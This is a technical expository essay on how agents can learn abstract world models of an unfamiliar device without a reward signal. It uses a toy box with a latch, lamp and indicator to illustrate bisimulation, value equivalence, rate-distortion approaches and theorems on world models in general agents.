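# Learning abstract models of unfamiliar objects without a reward signal

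## What is the problem of modelling an unfamiliar device without a reward?

A person can work out how an unfamiliar, unlabelled device works even without a task to do. They press buttons repeatedly, watch what changes, and after some minutes can predict much of what the device will do. They have then built a model of it. The model is never complete. It may cover the buttons and the lights but leave out the hum of the fan, which someone else might have included. Usually a task determines which details matter. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent (a person, an animal or a program that acts) learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward, and the reward determines exactly which details affect the result. Without a reward, it is not obvious what a good model may leave out.

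### States, actions and rewards

A *state* is a full description of the device at one moment, and an *action* is something the agent can do to it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a *controlled Markov process* as a set of states, a set of actions and a transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability that state $s'$ follows when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that, given the current state and action, earlier history doesn't help predict the next state. The definition includes no reward, so it describes how the world behaves separately from any goal. *Sparse Reward Processes* (2012) and *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) use the same structure.

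A *reward function* gives each state or action a number, called its reward, and the agent tries to accumulate reward. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions. The *value* of a state under a policy is the total reward the agent can expect from that state on.

Researchers use "world model" loosely. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, lists predictive models of dynamics, video generators and learned simulators among the things called world models. In the narrow sense, which suits a device with buttons, a world model is a learned predictor of what follows each action in each state. Richens and colleagues define this precisely as an estimate of every transition probability to within some error $\epsilon$ of the true one.

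An *abstraction* is a model that leaves out detail by treating some different states as the same. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) represents it as a function $\phi$ from true states to abstract states, and identifies the choice of what to discard as the theory's central question. Zhu writes that models capture the properties relevant to their purpose. For example, a model of the atmosphere captures what matters for forecasting the weather. An agent without a reward has no such purpose to guide its choice of what to leave out.

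An agent without a reward from an outside task may still have a reason to act. A task reward gives an agent *extrinsic motivation*. *Intrinsic motivation* is a drive that the agent computes from its own experience or model, such as a bonus for any outcome it failed to predict. Animals explore and play without a task reward, and Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, propose that the main function of intrinsic drives is to build world models that make later tasks easy to learn.

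### A box with eight states

For example, an unfamiliar device might be a small box with a latch (open or shut), a lamp (on or off) and an indicator light (red or green). All three are visible, and together they give the box eight possible states.

- Button A toggles the lamp if the latch is open, and does nothing if the latch is shut.
- Button B toggles the latch.
- The agent may also wait.
- At each step the indicator changes colour with probability 0.1, whatever the agent does.

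The indicator is an *exogenous feature*, a part of the state that changes regardless of what the agent does. Its current colour still helps predict its colour over the next few steps. If it is green now, the probability that it will be green is 0.9 after one step, 0.66 after five, and barely above 0.5 after twenty. Robots often encounter such features, and *ExoPredicator* (2025) addresses how robots can learn abstract models of worlds where some mechanisms run outside their control.

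The box's eight states can be grouped in 4,140 ways, and most of these groupings make poor models. One such model tracks only the lamp. When the lamp is off, pressing A turns it on if the latch is open and leaves it off if the latch is shut, so the abstract state does not determine what happens next. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* handles this with a weighting function, which sets how much each true state counts within its group. If the latch was open half the time, the lamp-only model gives button A a one-in-two chance of working. But ten presses in a row will either all work or all fail. The model also reflects the agent's habits as much as the box, since an agent that habitually left the latch open would have arrived at a different number.

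Call an abstraction *consistent* if the abstract state and the action together fix the probabilities of the next abstract state, whichever of the grouped true states the box is really in. Of the 4,140 groupings, exactly eight pass. (In the table, the lamp "agrees" with the indicator when it is on with green or off with red, and the latch agrees with the indicator when it is open with green or shut with red.)

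| What the abstraction tracks | Abstract states | What changes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1 | Nothing |
| Latch | 2 | B, always |
| Indicator | 2 | Chance, 0.1 per step |
| Whether latch and indicator agree | 2 | B with probability 0.9; A or waiting with probability 0.1 |
| Latch and lamp | 4 | B moves the latch; A moves the lamp if the latch is open |
| Latch and indicator | 4 | B moves the latch; chance moves the indicator |
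| Latch, and whether lamp and indicator agree | 4 | B moves the latch; with the latch open, A changes the agreement with probability 0.9; otherwise it changes with probability 0.1 |
| Latch, lamp and indicator | 8 | The full rules |

Any abstraction that includes the lamp must also include the latch, because the latch determines what button A does. This constraint comes from the box itself. The fourth row is as consistent as the others, even though it is a combination that no person would think of tracking.

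More data will not help the agent choose among the eight abstractions. Even if it has pressed buttons for a million steps and knows the transition probabilities for all 24 pairs of state and action, all eight are still true. The full model predicts the most, but the one-state model is also never wrong. A penalty for size doesn't settle the choice, because we would still have to decide how large the penalty should be.

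There is a respectable reply to this. The principle of minimum description length picks the model that gives the shortest code for the model and the data together, which does set a price on detail. But it presupposes that every observation is worth encoding, and that is the point in dispute. On the box, an agent that knows the rules and its own actions needs no further bits to record the latch and the lamp, while the indicator costs about 0.47 bits per step for ever. Nearly the whole of a long record would go on a light that may mean nothing. (Or it may be an overheating warning. The record would look the same.)

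A reward determines which details an abstract model must keep. If the agent earns a point for every step with the lamp on, its model needs the latch and the lamp but can drop the indicator. If it instead earns a point when the lamp and indicator agree, the model needs the latch and whether the two agree, but not whether the lamp is on. Both models have four abstract states, but the states are different. Value equivalence is one exact criterion for when details can be dropped without loss. Two models are value equivalent if they give the same value updates for a chosen set of policies and value functions.

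Keeping every detail may be safe for a box this small, but it quickly becomes impractical as devices get more complex. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that come without instructions, the screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours, which allows about $10^{4932}$ different pictures. An agent that treated each picture as a separate state would effectively never see the same state twice, and nothing it learned from one state would apply to the next.

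### Collecting experience and choosing detail

Discussions of exploration often confuse the question of which experience the agent should collect with the question of which details its model should keep. The million-step record contains all the experience the agent needs, but it doesn't determine which details to keep. An agent can just as easily choose the right details and collect the wrong experience. If it tracks the latch and the lamp, but starts with the latch shut and only ever presses A, it will conclude that A does nothing.

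*One Life to Learn* (2025) describes a system that separates collecting data from modelling it. A language model first explores a hostile survival game called Crafter-OO, and a separate stage then uses the recorded play to propose laws of the game, written as programs. The explorer lasted 400 steps on average and often failed to discover what it needed to craft the more advanced items. When it failed, the second stage had no record of a successful craft to work from, and being good at choosing detail could not make up for the missing data.

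Keller and colleagues build the same division into an experiment. They put 24 intrinsic drives into DreamerV3, a system that learns a world model and practises inside it, and combine them with three ways of learning what the model represents. Each drive rewards the agent for going to some places rather than others, but the researchers block the drive's training signal from reaching the world model, so the drive can affect the model only through the experience the agent collects. The representation method determines what information the model keeps. One method rebuilds the whole observation, one predicts an encoding of the next observation, and one matches the model's internal state to an encoding of the current observation. In the case of the box, a method that rebuilds the whole observation would push the model to keep the indicator's colour, whichever drive had led the agent to press the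 buttons.

The separation is not perfect, even there. The drives depend on the world only through the model's internal state, so if the model has dropped the indicator, the indicator cannot produce surprise. An early choice of detail can therefore affect what the agent collects later. The two questions still need separate answers, because a good answer to one does not guarantee a good answer to the other.

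### Two substitutes for a reward

One candidate is *reward-robustness*: doing acceptably under every reward function in a given set, or on average over a distribution of them. Such a distribution is a *reward prior*, a statement of which rewards may come later and how likely each is. "Acceptably" usually means low *regret*, the shortfall of the agent's result from the best achievable one. Richens and colleagues give a version with goals in place of rewards. A goal may be a chain of sub-goals (open the latch, then light the lamp) or a choice between chains, and its depth $n$ is the length of the longest chain. Their agent must satisfy

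$$P(\text{goal achieved by the agent}) \ge (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi} P(\text{goal achieved by } \pi)$$

for every goal up to depth $n$, where $\pi$ ranges over all policies and $\delta$ is the tolerated rate of failure. An agent that judges abstractions this way keeps a detail if dropping it would push some goal in the set below the line.

The other candidate is intrinsic motivation. Keller and colleagues sort intrinsic drives into three families. Curiosity rewards surprise, uncertainty or learning. An entropy drive rewards the agent for visiting states it has rarely seen, even if it could have predicted them. A competency drive rewards the agent for being able to bring about outcomes that it can reliably tell apart. The best-known competency drive is empowerment, which is the most information an agent's actions can carry about the states that follow.

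An intrinsic drive such as curiosity also produces numbers for the agent to accumulate, but it differs from a reward function as *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* defines it. That paper lets reward depend only on the current state, the action and the next state, not on the history. Curiosity does depend on the history, because the agent is surprised by the first press of button B but not by the hundredth, even though the latch moves the same way both times.

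The candidates also differ in which part of the problem they address first. Reward-robustness is a standard for the finished model, from which a way to collect the necessary experience must still be worked out. Intrinsic motivation guides the agent's next action but leaves open which details the model should keep.

### Three situations that all look like "no reward"

In the strictest case, the learner receives no reward while exploring and none later. The explorer in *One Life to Learn* gets no rewards from the game and no goal from a person, although its prompt tells it to experience as many hidden mechanics as it can, which amounts to an intrinsic drive stated in English. Without a later task, there is nothing to evaluate the learned model against, so researchers tend to supply one at the end. Keller and colleagues use *zero-shot control*, which means acting well on a newly stated reward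 with no further practice in the environment.

A hidden goal is a different matter. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, describes games in which the agent never learns the objective from anyone and has to infer what counts as winning. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, point out that the agent also gets no list of objects, so it must decide which parts of the picture are things, and which of their properties make up the state, before it can ask how anything changes. Feedback exists, but it comes only when a level ends. Sparse rewards, as *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) observes, give no signal at the beginning, and the foundation made sure that luck would not help much: it required every level after the opening one to survive a million steps of random play unbeaten. (This is no longer a barrier to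 AI systems. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra when it could carry its reasoning from move to move, and 70.3% under the standard set-up.)

Until an agent first reaches a hidden goal, it is in the same position as an agent with no goal. Reaching it gives the agent evidence about what the goal is. Suppose a box chimes when its latch is shut, its lamp is on and its indicator is green, and nobody has told the agent this. Random pressing will usually produce a chime within a few dozen steps. If the agent has also seen the box stay silent with the latch shut, the lamp on and the indicator red, it now has evidence that the chime depends on the indicator, which it could not have got from watching the indicator alone.

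In the remaining situation, there is a reward, but the agent learns what it is only later. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020), an agent first acts for a number of episodes with no reward. It then receives a reward function, which an adversary may have chosen, and must compute a near-optimal policy from its records, without further contact with the environment. Success is measured by how few episodes the agent needed. *Sparse Reward Processes* is less restrictive, because the agent keeps acting in the same environment after an opponent reveals a new payoff function at the start of each stage.

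*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents WorldTest, a protocol in which an agent, either a person or a program, explores a small grid world without reward and can reset it at will. The agent knows in advance what type of test will follow, but not the details. The test may be to fill in a hidden part of the final scene, notice when the rules have changed, or plan a route to a target arrangement.

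Each task would require a model of the box to track different things. To plan for a lit lamp behind a shut latch, the agent needs to model the latch and the lamp. To infer the indicator's colour from a glimpse two steps earlier, it needs to model only the indicator. An agent that had left the indicator out of its model as irrelevant would not notice if the rules changed so that the indicator flipped with probability 0.3.

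## How does a known reward tell an agent what to leave out?

A reward function lets an agent choose among the eight consistent abstractions of the box, which it could not do from a million steps of data alone. Researchers have proposed several standards for this choice, which differ in what the agent must still get right after it drops the detail.

### Keeping the dynamics and the reward

*Bisimulation* is the strictest standard. In the form that *Stable Offline Value Function Learning with Bisimulation-based Representations* (2024) gives, an abstraction $\phi$ is a bisimulation if $\phi(s_1)=\phi(s_2)$ implies, for every action $a$ and every abstract state $x$,

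$$R(s_1,a)=R(s_2,a)\quad\text{and}\quad\sum_{s'\in x}P(s'\mid s_1,a)=\sum_{s'\in x}P(s'\mid s_2,a).$$

Two states may share a group only if each action earns the same reward in both and leads to each group with the same probability. The probability requirement is the consistency condition that eight groupings of the box met. The reward requirement is new, and it selects among those groupings.

Dean and Givan's *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* gives an algorithm that takes any starting partition of the states and finds its coarsest refinement that meets the second condition. Suppose the box gives a point for every step with the lamp on. The agent starts with two blocks, lamp on and lamp off, and looks for an action whose effect differs between states in the same block. Button A lights a dark lamp only if the latch is open, so the agent splits both blocks by the latch. No action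 separates the states within any of the resulting four blocks, so the procedure stops without splitting by the indicator.

If the box rewards an open latch instead, the agent starts with two states, open and shut, and has no reason to split either. If the box rewards agreement between the lamp and the indicator, four states are again enough, but only if the indicator turns red exactly as often as it turns green and the agent can create a new variable for "agreement". An agent that can only keep or drop whole sensors needs all three, and so all eight states.

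### Keeping only the values, or only the best action

Bisimulation preserves predictions that the agent may never use. A looser standard needs the function $Q^*(s,a)$, the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then acts as well as possible. As is usual, each later step counts for a little less, by a discount factor $\gamma$:

$$Q^*(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a').$$

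For the lamp reward and $\gamma=0.9$, the values are:

| State | Press A | Press B | Wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Latch open, lamp on | 9.1 | 10 | 10 |
| Latch shut, lamp on | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Latch open, lamp off | 9 | 7.29 | 8.1 |
| Latch shut, lamp off | 7.29 | 8.1 | 7.29 |

Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, list several abstractions that rest on these numbers, each looser than the one before:

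- $\phi_{Q^*}$ merges two states only if $Q^*(s_1,a)=Q^*(s_2,a)$ for every action. No two rows of the table match, so the box still needs four states.
- $\phi_{a^*}$ merges them only if they share a best action $a^*$ and $Q^*(s_1,a^*)=Q^*(s_2,a^*)$. The top two rows both allow waiting, at a value of 10, so three states are enough.
- $\phi_{\pi^*}$ merges them if they share a best action, whatever its value. "Press A if the latch is open and the lamp is off, otherwise press B" is an optimal policy (with the lamp on, B just works the latch to no effect), so two states are enough.

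The three-state model is not one of the eight consistent groupings. It cannot predict what button A will do while the lamp is on. The agent loses no reward from this, because waiting is then at least as good as pressing A.

The two-state model merges too much. One of its groups contains both states with the lamp on, plus the dark box with its latch shut. If the agent weights these three equally when it plans, waiting appears to earn two thirds of a point per step forever, because the lamp is on in two of them, and both buttons appear to do worse. An agent that follows this plan when the box is dark and the latch is shut will wait indefinitely, and the lamp will never come on. Two states are enough to represent the optimal policy, but not to find it by planning. Walsh and colleagues state the general result that planning with bisimulation, $\phi_{Q^*}$ or $\phi_{a^*}$ yields a policy that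 is optimal in the real environment, while planning with $\phi_{\pi^*}$ can fail to.

To know which states share a $Q^*$, the agent must already have solved the task, and by then it no longer needs to know what it could have ignored for that task. Walsh and colleagues accept this limitation because they want to reuse the abstraction on later, related tasks. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) avoids the problem by treating both the environment and the language model as black boxes and judging an abstraction by how well the unchanged agent performs with it. This approach still needs a measure of performance, but not $Q^*$.

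### Models that give the same values

An agent can also drop detail without grouping states at all. *Value equivalence*, which Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) introduced in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compares whole models by what they contribute to planning. The basic step of planning is the *Bellman operator*. Given a policy $\pi$ and a function $v$ that assigns a number to each state, it produces a new function:

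$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[r(s,A)+\gamma\,v(S')\right],$$

where $A$ is the action the policy picks and $S'$ is the state that follows. If $v$ is a rough estimate of how good each state is, $\mathcal{T}_\pi v$ is a better one, because it includes one step of actual reward. Repeating the step leads to the true value of the policy. A model $\tilde m$ has its own operator $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi$, which uses the model's rewards and probabilities in place of the real ones. Once the agent has chosen which policies $\Pi$ and which functions $\mathcal{V}$ matter to it, two models are value equivalent if

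$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v=\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v\quad\text{for every }\pi\in\Pi\text{ and every }v\in\mathcal{V}.$$

Let $\mathcal{V}$ contain a single function, equal to 1 when the lamp is on and 0 otherwise. A model with the right rewards then passes if it gives the right probability that the lamp is on after each action in each state. It can be wrong about everything else. For example, it might predict that button B turns the indicator green and leaves the latch alone, even if neither is true.

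Such a model is useless for planning more than one step ahead, so the agent needs more functions. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every function of the latch and the lamp, the model must predict both correctly, but it can assign any values to the 24 probabilities that the indicator will be green next. If the agent's policies also ignore the indicator, each Bellman step turns one function of the latch and the lamp into another, so errors in those probabilities never affect its plans.

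The central result of the theory is that as the sets of policies and functions grow, the equivalent class can only lose models, and the true model always stays in it. Grimm and colleagues proved that when the sets include all policies and all functions, only the true model is left.

For a finite device the reason is simple algebra. Take the policies that always press one button, and suppose the model $\tilde p$ has the right rewards. Then equivalence for a function $v$ means that, for every state and action,

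$$\sum_{s'}\left(\tilde p(s'\mid s,a)-p(s'\mid s,a)\right)v(s')=0.$$

Each function therefore places one linear constraint on the eight probabilities for each state-action pair. Eight independent functions leave only one solution, $\tilde p=p$. On the box, seven can be enough because the probabilities must add up to one. The general bound on the number of free dimensions is $|S|(|S||A|-mk)$ for $m$ independent policies and $k$ independent functions. With the box's three actions and three such policies, this is $8(24-3k)$, which reaches zero at $k=8$.

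So the collapse takes surprisingly few policies, one per action, but as many functions as there are states. On a device with a great many states, an agent can use far fewer functions and stop short of the collapse, as Grimm and colleagues think it should. They compared value-equivalent models with models fitted by maximum likelihood, the usual method, on three small tasks: moving through four rooms, catching a falling object, and balancing a pole on a cart. They limited how complex the models could be. The value-equivalent models led to better policies throughout, with the largest gap under the tightest limit. Maximum likelihood spreads a small model's accuracy over every transition, including the ones that don't matter. These are toy problems, but Grimm and colleagues also argue that the same principle explains the success of MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind that plans inside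 a learned model.

Choosing $\mathcal{V}$ by hand is a nuisance, and Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) removed the need for it in *Proper Value Equivalence*. Their condition compares the results of applying the operator endlessly instead of once. Since that process ends at the policy's true value from any starting function, the condition becomes

$$\tilde v_\pi=v_\pi\quad\text{for every }\pi\in\Pi.$$

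For a fixed reward, this class generally does not shrink to a single model, even when $\Pi$ contains all policies. Many different models can remain, and the best policy in any of them is also the best in the real environment. A model only has to match the values of the deterministic policies for this to hold. Modifying MuZero to use this idea gave a small but significant improvement on Atari games.

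The proper version lets a model have arbitrary dynamics for features that affect no policy's value. On the box, an agent that must value every policy correctly still has to model the indicator, because some policies needlessly base their actions on it. For example, one policy presses A only when the latch is open, the lamp is off and the indicator is green, and otherwise waits. This is a poor way to earn the lamp reward, but the agent must still value it correctly. Starting from an open latch, a dark lamp and a red indicator, the policy's value is about 4.3. A model in which the indicator flips with probability 0.3 instead of 0.1 would give about 6.6.

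Later work applies value equivalence to agents with changing goals. In *VPFlow* (2026), a planner for goal-reaching tasks, the model only needs to predict a state that is as good for the current goal as the actual future state.

### People with a goal ignore most of the maze

People with a goal seem to simplify in a similar way. In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021) showed participants a map of a maze with black walls in the shape of a cross, seven blue obstacles, a starting point and a goal. Participants moved a dot to the goal. They could see the whole maze, so they didn't need to explore. The experiment tested which obstacles they took into account when planning.

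The theory treats each obstacle as a rule of cause and effect (move here and you will be blocked). A *construal* $c$ is the set of rules a person plans with. Its worth is

$$\text{VOR}(c)=U(\pi_c)-|c|.$$

Here $\pi_c$ is the best plan for the simplified maze, $U(\pi_c)$ is the result of following that plan in the real maze, and $|c|$ is the number of obstacles in the construal. Each step and each obstacle in the construal subtracts one point, so an obstacle is roughly worth noticing if ignoring it would waste more than one step. The researchers computed this value for every subset of obstacles and used the results to derive the probability that a person would include each obstacle.

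In the first experiment, 161 people each solved twelve mazes and then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. The theory predicted their ratings. A stricter test used mazes in which some obstacles lay far from the best route but still determined which route was best. After solving these mazes, 78 people saw two obstacles and had to pick the one that had been there. The theory predicted their accuracy and their confidence.

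Looking at the maze or moving through it, without planning, could also have shaped what people remembered. So the team showed other people the same patterns for the same length of time but gave them an unrelated task, and had another group follow a trail of breadcrumbs along an earlier participant's path. Construal still predicted the planners' memories after the team allowed for both. In a statistical model that combined construal with ten rival predictors, including an obstacle's distance from the path, removing construal worsened the fit the most or second most on all nine measures.

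This is good evidence about what people keep, and weaker evidence about how they choose it. The researchers' own calculation plans through every possible construal in order to find the one that makes planning easy, which nobody does in their head, and Ho and colleagues leave the real process open. (*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) takes the approach from mazes to driving scenes.)

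A construal can be smaller than any of the abstractions above because it only has to work from the starting state. If the box starts with its latch open and its lamp off, a person needs only "A toggles the lamp" for the lamp reward and can leave out the latch.

### Paying for detail in bits

*Deciding What to Model* (Arumugam and Van Roy, 2022) penalizes information, whereas Ho's team penalizes each rule. The agent doesn't know its environment $\mathcal{M}^\star$ and starts with a probability distribution over what it might be. In *posterior sampling*, a standard method, the agent draws one environment from its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for an episode, updates its beliefs and repeats. An agent using this method keeps trying to learn everything. Arumugam and Van Roy give the example of an environment with many parts that all respond to every action, where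 the $n$th part adds at most $1/n$ to the reward per step. The thousandth part can add no more than a thousandth of a point, yet the agent will keep working to understand it.

Their remedy comes from *rate-distortion theory*, the mathematics of lossy compression, which also sets how much a photograph can shrink for a given loss of quality. The *distortion* between the real environment and a simplified one $\widetilde{\mathcal{M}}$ is the largest squared difference between their Bellman updates, over all states and over the chosen policies and functions. The *rate* is the least information about the real environment that a simplified one can carry while keeping the expected distortion within a limit $D$:

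$$\mathcal{R}(D)=\inf_{\widetilde{\mathcal{M}}}\ \mathbb{I}(\mathcal{M}^\star;\widetilde{\mathcal{M}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}\left[d(\mathcal{M}^\star,\widetilde{\mathcal{M}})\right]\le D.$$

In each episode the agent draws an environment from its beliefs, compresses it to this limit, and follows the best policy for the compressed version. Over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, its expected regret is at most

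$$\sqrt{\bar\Gamma K\,\mathcal{R}(D)}+2KH\sqrt{D}.$$

The left-hand term is the regret from learning the simplified environment, where $\bar\Gamma$ limits the agent's regret per bit learned. The right-hand term is the regret that simplifying adds. With ten steps per episode and $D=0.0001$, the agent loses at most 0.2 of a possible ten points per episode by simplifying.

The reward lost to learning grows with the square root of the number of episodes, while the reward lost to simplifying grows in direct proportion to it. If the bound is a fair guide, an agent that will use a device briefly should learn a crude model, and one that will use it for years should learn a more detailed one. An agent with a fixed memory can instead start from the number of bits it can hold and find the least distortion they allow. The guarantee depends on a finite $\bar\Gamma$, but Arumugam and Van Roy leave proving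 that one exists to future work.

The collapse of value equivalence also occurs here, but by degrees. Enlarging the set of policies or functions never lowers the number of bits the agent needs, and usually raises it. When the researchers used a narrower standard, measuring distortion by $Q^*$ alone, their regret bound for exact models grew only with the square root of the number of states instead of with the number itself.

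### Taking the reward away

Suppose now that the box gives no reward in any state. Dean and Givan's procedure starts from a single block, because all eight states have the same reward. Every action leads from that block back to it with certainty, so the procedure never splits it, and the agent is left with the one-state model.

Bisimulation also has a graded version, which measures how different two states are under a policy $\pi$ instead of asking whether they match exactly:

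$$d(s_i,s_j)=c_R\,|r_i-r_j|+c_T\,W_1(d)(P_i,P_j).$$

The left-hand term compares the states' rewards, and the right-hand term compares where the states lead. $W_1$ is the smallest average distance, measured by $d$ itself, that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. Because $c_T$ is below 1, differences further in the future count for less. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* that no distance can exceed $\frac{c_R}{1-c_T}$ times the largest difference in reward, so when reward is zero everywhere, every distance is zero. An agent that learns its representation from these distances will then treat all states as the same.

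Their fix replaces the real rewards with the output of a learned predictor, which always has some random spread. This spread keeps the states distinct until the agent receives rewards. If it never receives any, the spread is only noise, and the agent has no reason to separate the lamp from the indicator. *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (2021) handles scarce rewards by adding an intrinsic reward for prediction errors.

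The other methods also fail without a reward. If all rewards are zero, every policy has a value of zero in every model with zero rewards, so all such models are properly value equivalent, including one in which the buttons do nothing. The best construal contains no rules, because no plan beats any other and each rule still subtracts a point. If Arumugam and Van Roy's agent knows there is no reward and judges models only by the value functions of its policies, it needs zero bits of information.

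An agent can avoid this by requiring more of its abstraction, but then it usually can't drop anything. *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces rewards with observations in the bisimulation condition, so two states may share a group only if they look the same. The box's eight states all look different, so the agent must keep all eight. Requiring correct updates for every function has the same effect. Even rewards can require too much detail if there are enough different ones. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) proved in *Inverting the Bellman Equation* that the values for enough different rewards determine the true transition probabilities exactly.

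## What does being ready for every possible reward demand?

An agent that must be ready for any reward can leave out much less than one that knows its reward. Letcher's result is about correct values, but an agent can act well without them, and perhaps a large stock of good habits would be enough. The remaining questions are what an agent must know to serve every goal, and how much experience it needs to learn it.

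### Reading a model out of an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues proved that an agent cannot achieve every goal through habits alone. Their agent achieves every goal up to depth $n$ at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible policy does. The proof doesn't depend on how the agent learned to do this, and it doesn't require inspecting the agent's internals. They assume that the environment has finitely many states and fixed rules, that every state can be reached from every other by some sequence of actions, and that there are at least two actions. They also assume that the agent sees the whole state and always makes the same choice given the same goal and history. The box meets all the conditions on the environment.

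The proof treats certain goals as bets. Suppose the latch is shut, the lamp is off and the indicator is green. Pressing B opens the latch, and the indicator stays green with probability 0.9. To find out whether an agent knows this number, an observer gives it the goal of pressing B from this state ten times, returning to the state between presses. The agent can succeed either if the indicator stays green on at most $k$ of the ten presses or if it stays green on more than $k$. It must use its first action to declare which outcome it is aiming for. For example, waiting could signal "at most $k$" and pressing A could signal "more than $k$".

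Because the goal sets no deadline, a competent agent eventually returns to the starting state with probability 1. The chance of winning therefore depends only on $k$ and the probability that the observer wants to know. "More than eight" wins with probability 0.74 at $k=8$, and "at most nine" wins with probability 0.65 at $k=9$, so a faultless agent switches its bet at $k=9$. The observer divides nine by ten to get 0.9, and can repeat this procedure for all 192 combinations of state, action and next state in the box.

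A bet on $N$ presses has depth $2N+1$: one sub-goal for the declaration, and two for each press (reach the state and press B, then get the right outcome). For an agent with failure rate $\delta$ and maximum depth $n$, the theorem limits the error of the recovered probability to

$$\left|\hat P(s'\mid s,a)-P(s'\mid s,a)\right|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(s'\mid s,a)\left(1-P(s'\mid s,a)\right)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

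For the indicator's 0.9, the bound is:

| Goal depth $n$ | No failures | $\delta=0.5$ | $\delta=0.9$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 101 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| 1,001 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

An agent that often fails must still know the indicator well if the goals it pursues are deep enough. For example, an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as it could on goals a thousand sub-goals deep must know the indicator about as well as a perfect agent limited to goals 101 sub-goals deep.

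The theorem shows that the agent's choices contain the information. Richens and colleagues add that it doesn't show that the agent uses this information to plan, or that the agent knows anything in a deeper sense. An agent could pass every bet without any part that an engineer would call a model.

They tested the recovery procedure on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' bets, using a simpler set of goals than the one in the proof. At depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely on some goals, which meant the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. The experiment is good evidence that an observer can extract a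 model from behaviour, but because these agents planned with an explicit learned model, it provides no evidence about whether an agent without one would acquire a model.

### Short-sighted agents and rare events

Agents that only care about the next step are exempt. Richens and colleagues proved that if every goal must come true immediately after the agent's first action, even an optimal agent's choices put no limit on any transition probability. The agent only needs to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely. If the goal is a green light on the next step, all three of the box's actions are equally good, and the agent's choice would be just as good if the light changed colour four times in ten. The longer bets are informative because the agent has to compare two outcomes of the same action.

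The bound is also loose for rare events. Suppose pressing B jams the box with probability 0.001, and the jam later clears. At depth 101 the bound on this probability is about 0.0045, more than four times the probability. There will probably be no jam in fifty presses, so "at most $k$ jams" is the right bet for every $k$, and an agent that believed jams were impossible would bet perfectly. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent that has a limited depth or sometimes fails may need only a sparse model of the more common transitions.

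That conclusion needs qualifying, because the agent must succeed at every goal of the given depth, and some are less forgiving of ignoring jams. One such goal lets the agent choose between aiming for a jam on the next press and aiming for four colour changes in a row. Four changes have a probability of 0.0001, so an agent that thought jams impossible would choose them and succeed a tenth as often as it could by aiming for a jam. It would fail the test unless $\delta$ were at least 0.9. On a box that has an indicator to compare an event with, the event's probability must be much lower than 0.001 before the agent can safely ignore it.

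### Agents that randomise, and states they can't see

Two of the assumptions are unrealistic for most learning agents, because many choose their actions partly at random and few see the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

Randomising agents still need a model, as long as their failure rate is below one half. The proof breaks down at one half because an agent that knows nothing can flip a coin to choose its side of each bet and always win at least half as often as the best agent. Below one half, the guarantee is weaker than for deterministic agents. With fifty presses and a failure rate of 0.2, the error bound on the indicator's 0.9 is about 0.09, compared with 0.05 in the original theorem.

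Cifuentes also replaced the bets with much simpler ones. The two sides of a bet on "at most 45 greens in fifty presses" together cover about $10^{15}$ exact sequences. His version offers a choice between only two sequences, such as a single colour change and a run of $k$ presses with no change. If an optimal agent knows that the light changes with probability 0.1, it prefers the run up to $k = 21$ and the single change from $k = 22$, because runs of those lengths have probabilities of 0.109 and 0.098. If the light changed with probability 0.2, the agent would switch at $k = 8$. These goals are easier to state, yet the error shrinks faster, in proportion to $\log n/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$.

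The result also extends to hidden states, even if every state looks the same to the agent. With no deadline, an agent that presses buttons at random will eventually reach the right state and press the right button, whether or not it notices, so only the opening bet takes intelligence. But the goals still refer to the true states. If someone tapes over the box's indicator, an agent that must win bets about the hidden colour has to know the 0.9. An agent whose goals refer only to what it can see doesn't need to know it, because nothing visible depends on the light. Cifuentes points out that goals about observations may leave the true probabilities undetermined, and that a penalty for slowness might also break the result.

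Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, starts from observations and from a weaker kind of competence. He doesn't require the agent to do well at every goal, only to have low regret on average over a given collection of bets. For one bet whose two sides win with probabilities $\tfrac12+m$ and $\tfrac12-m$, an agent that picks the worse side with probability $w$ has a relative regret of

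$$\delta=w\cdot\frac{4m}{1+2m}.$$

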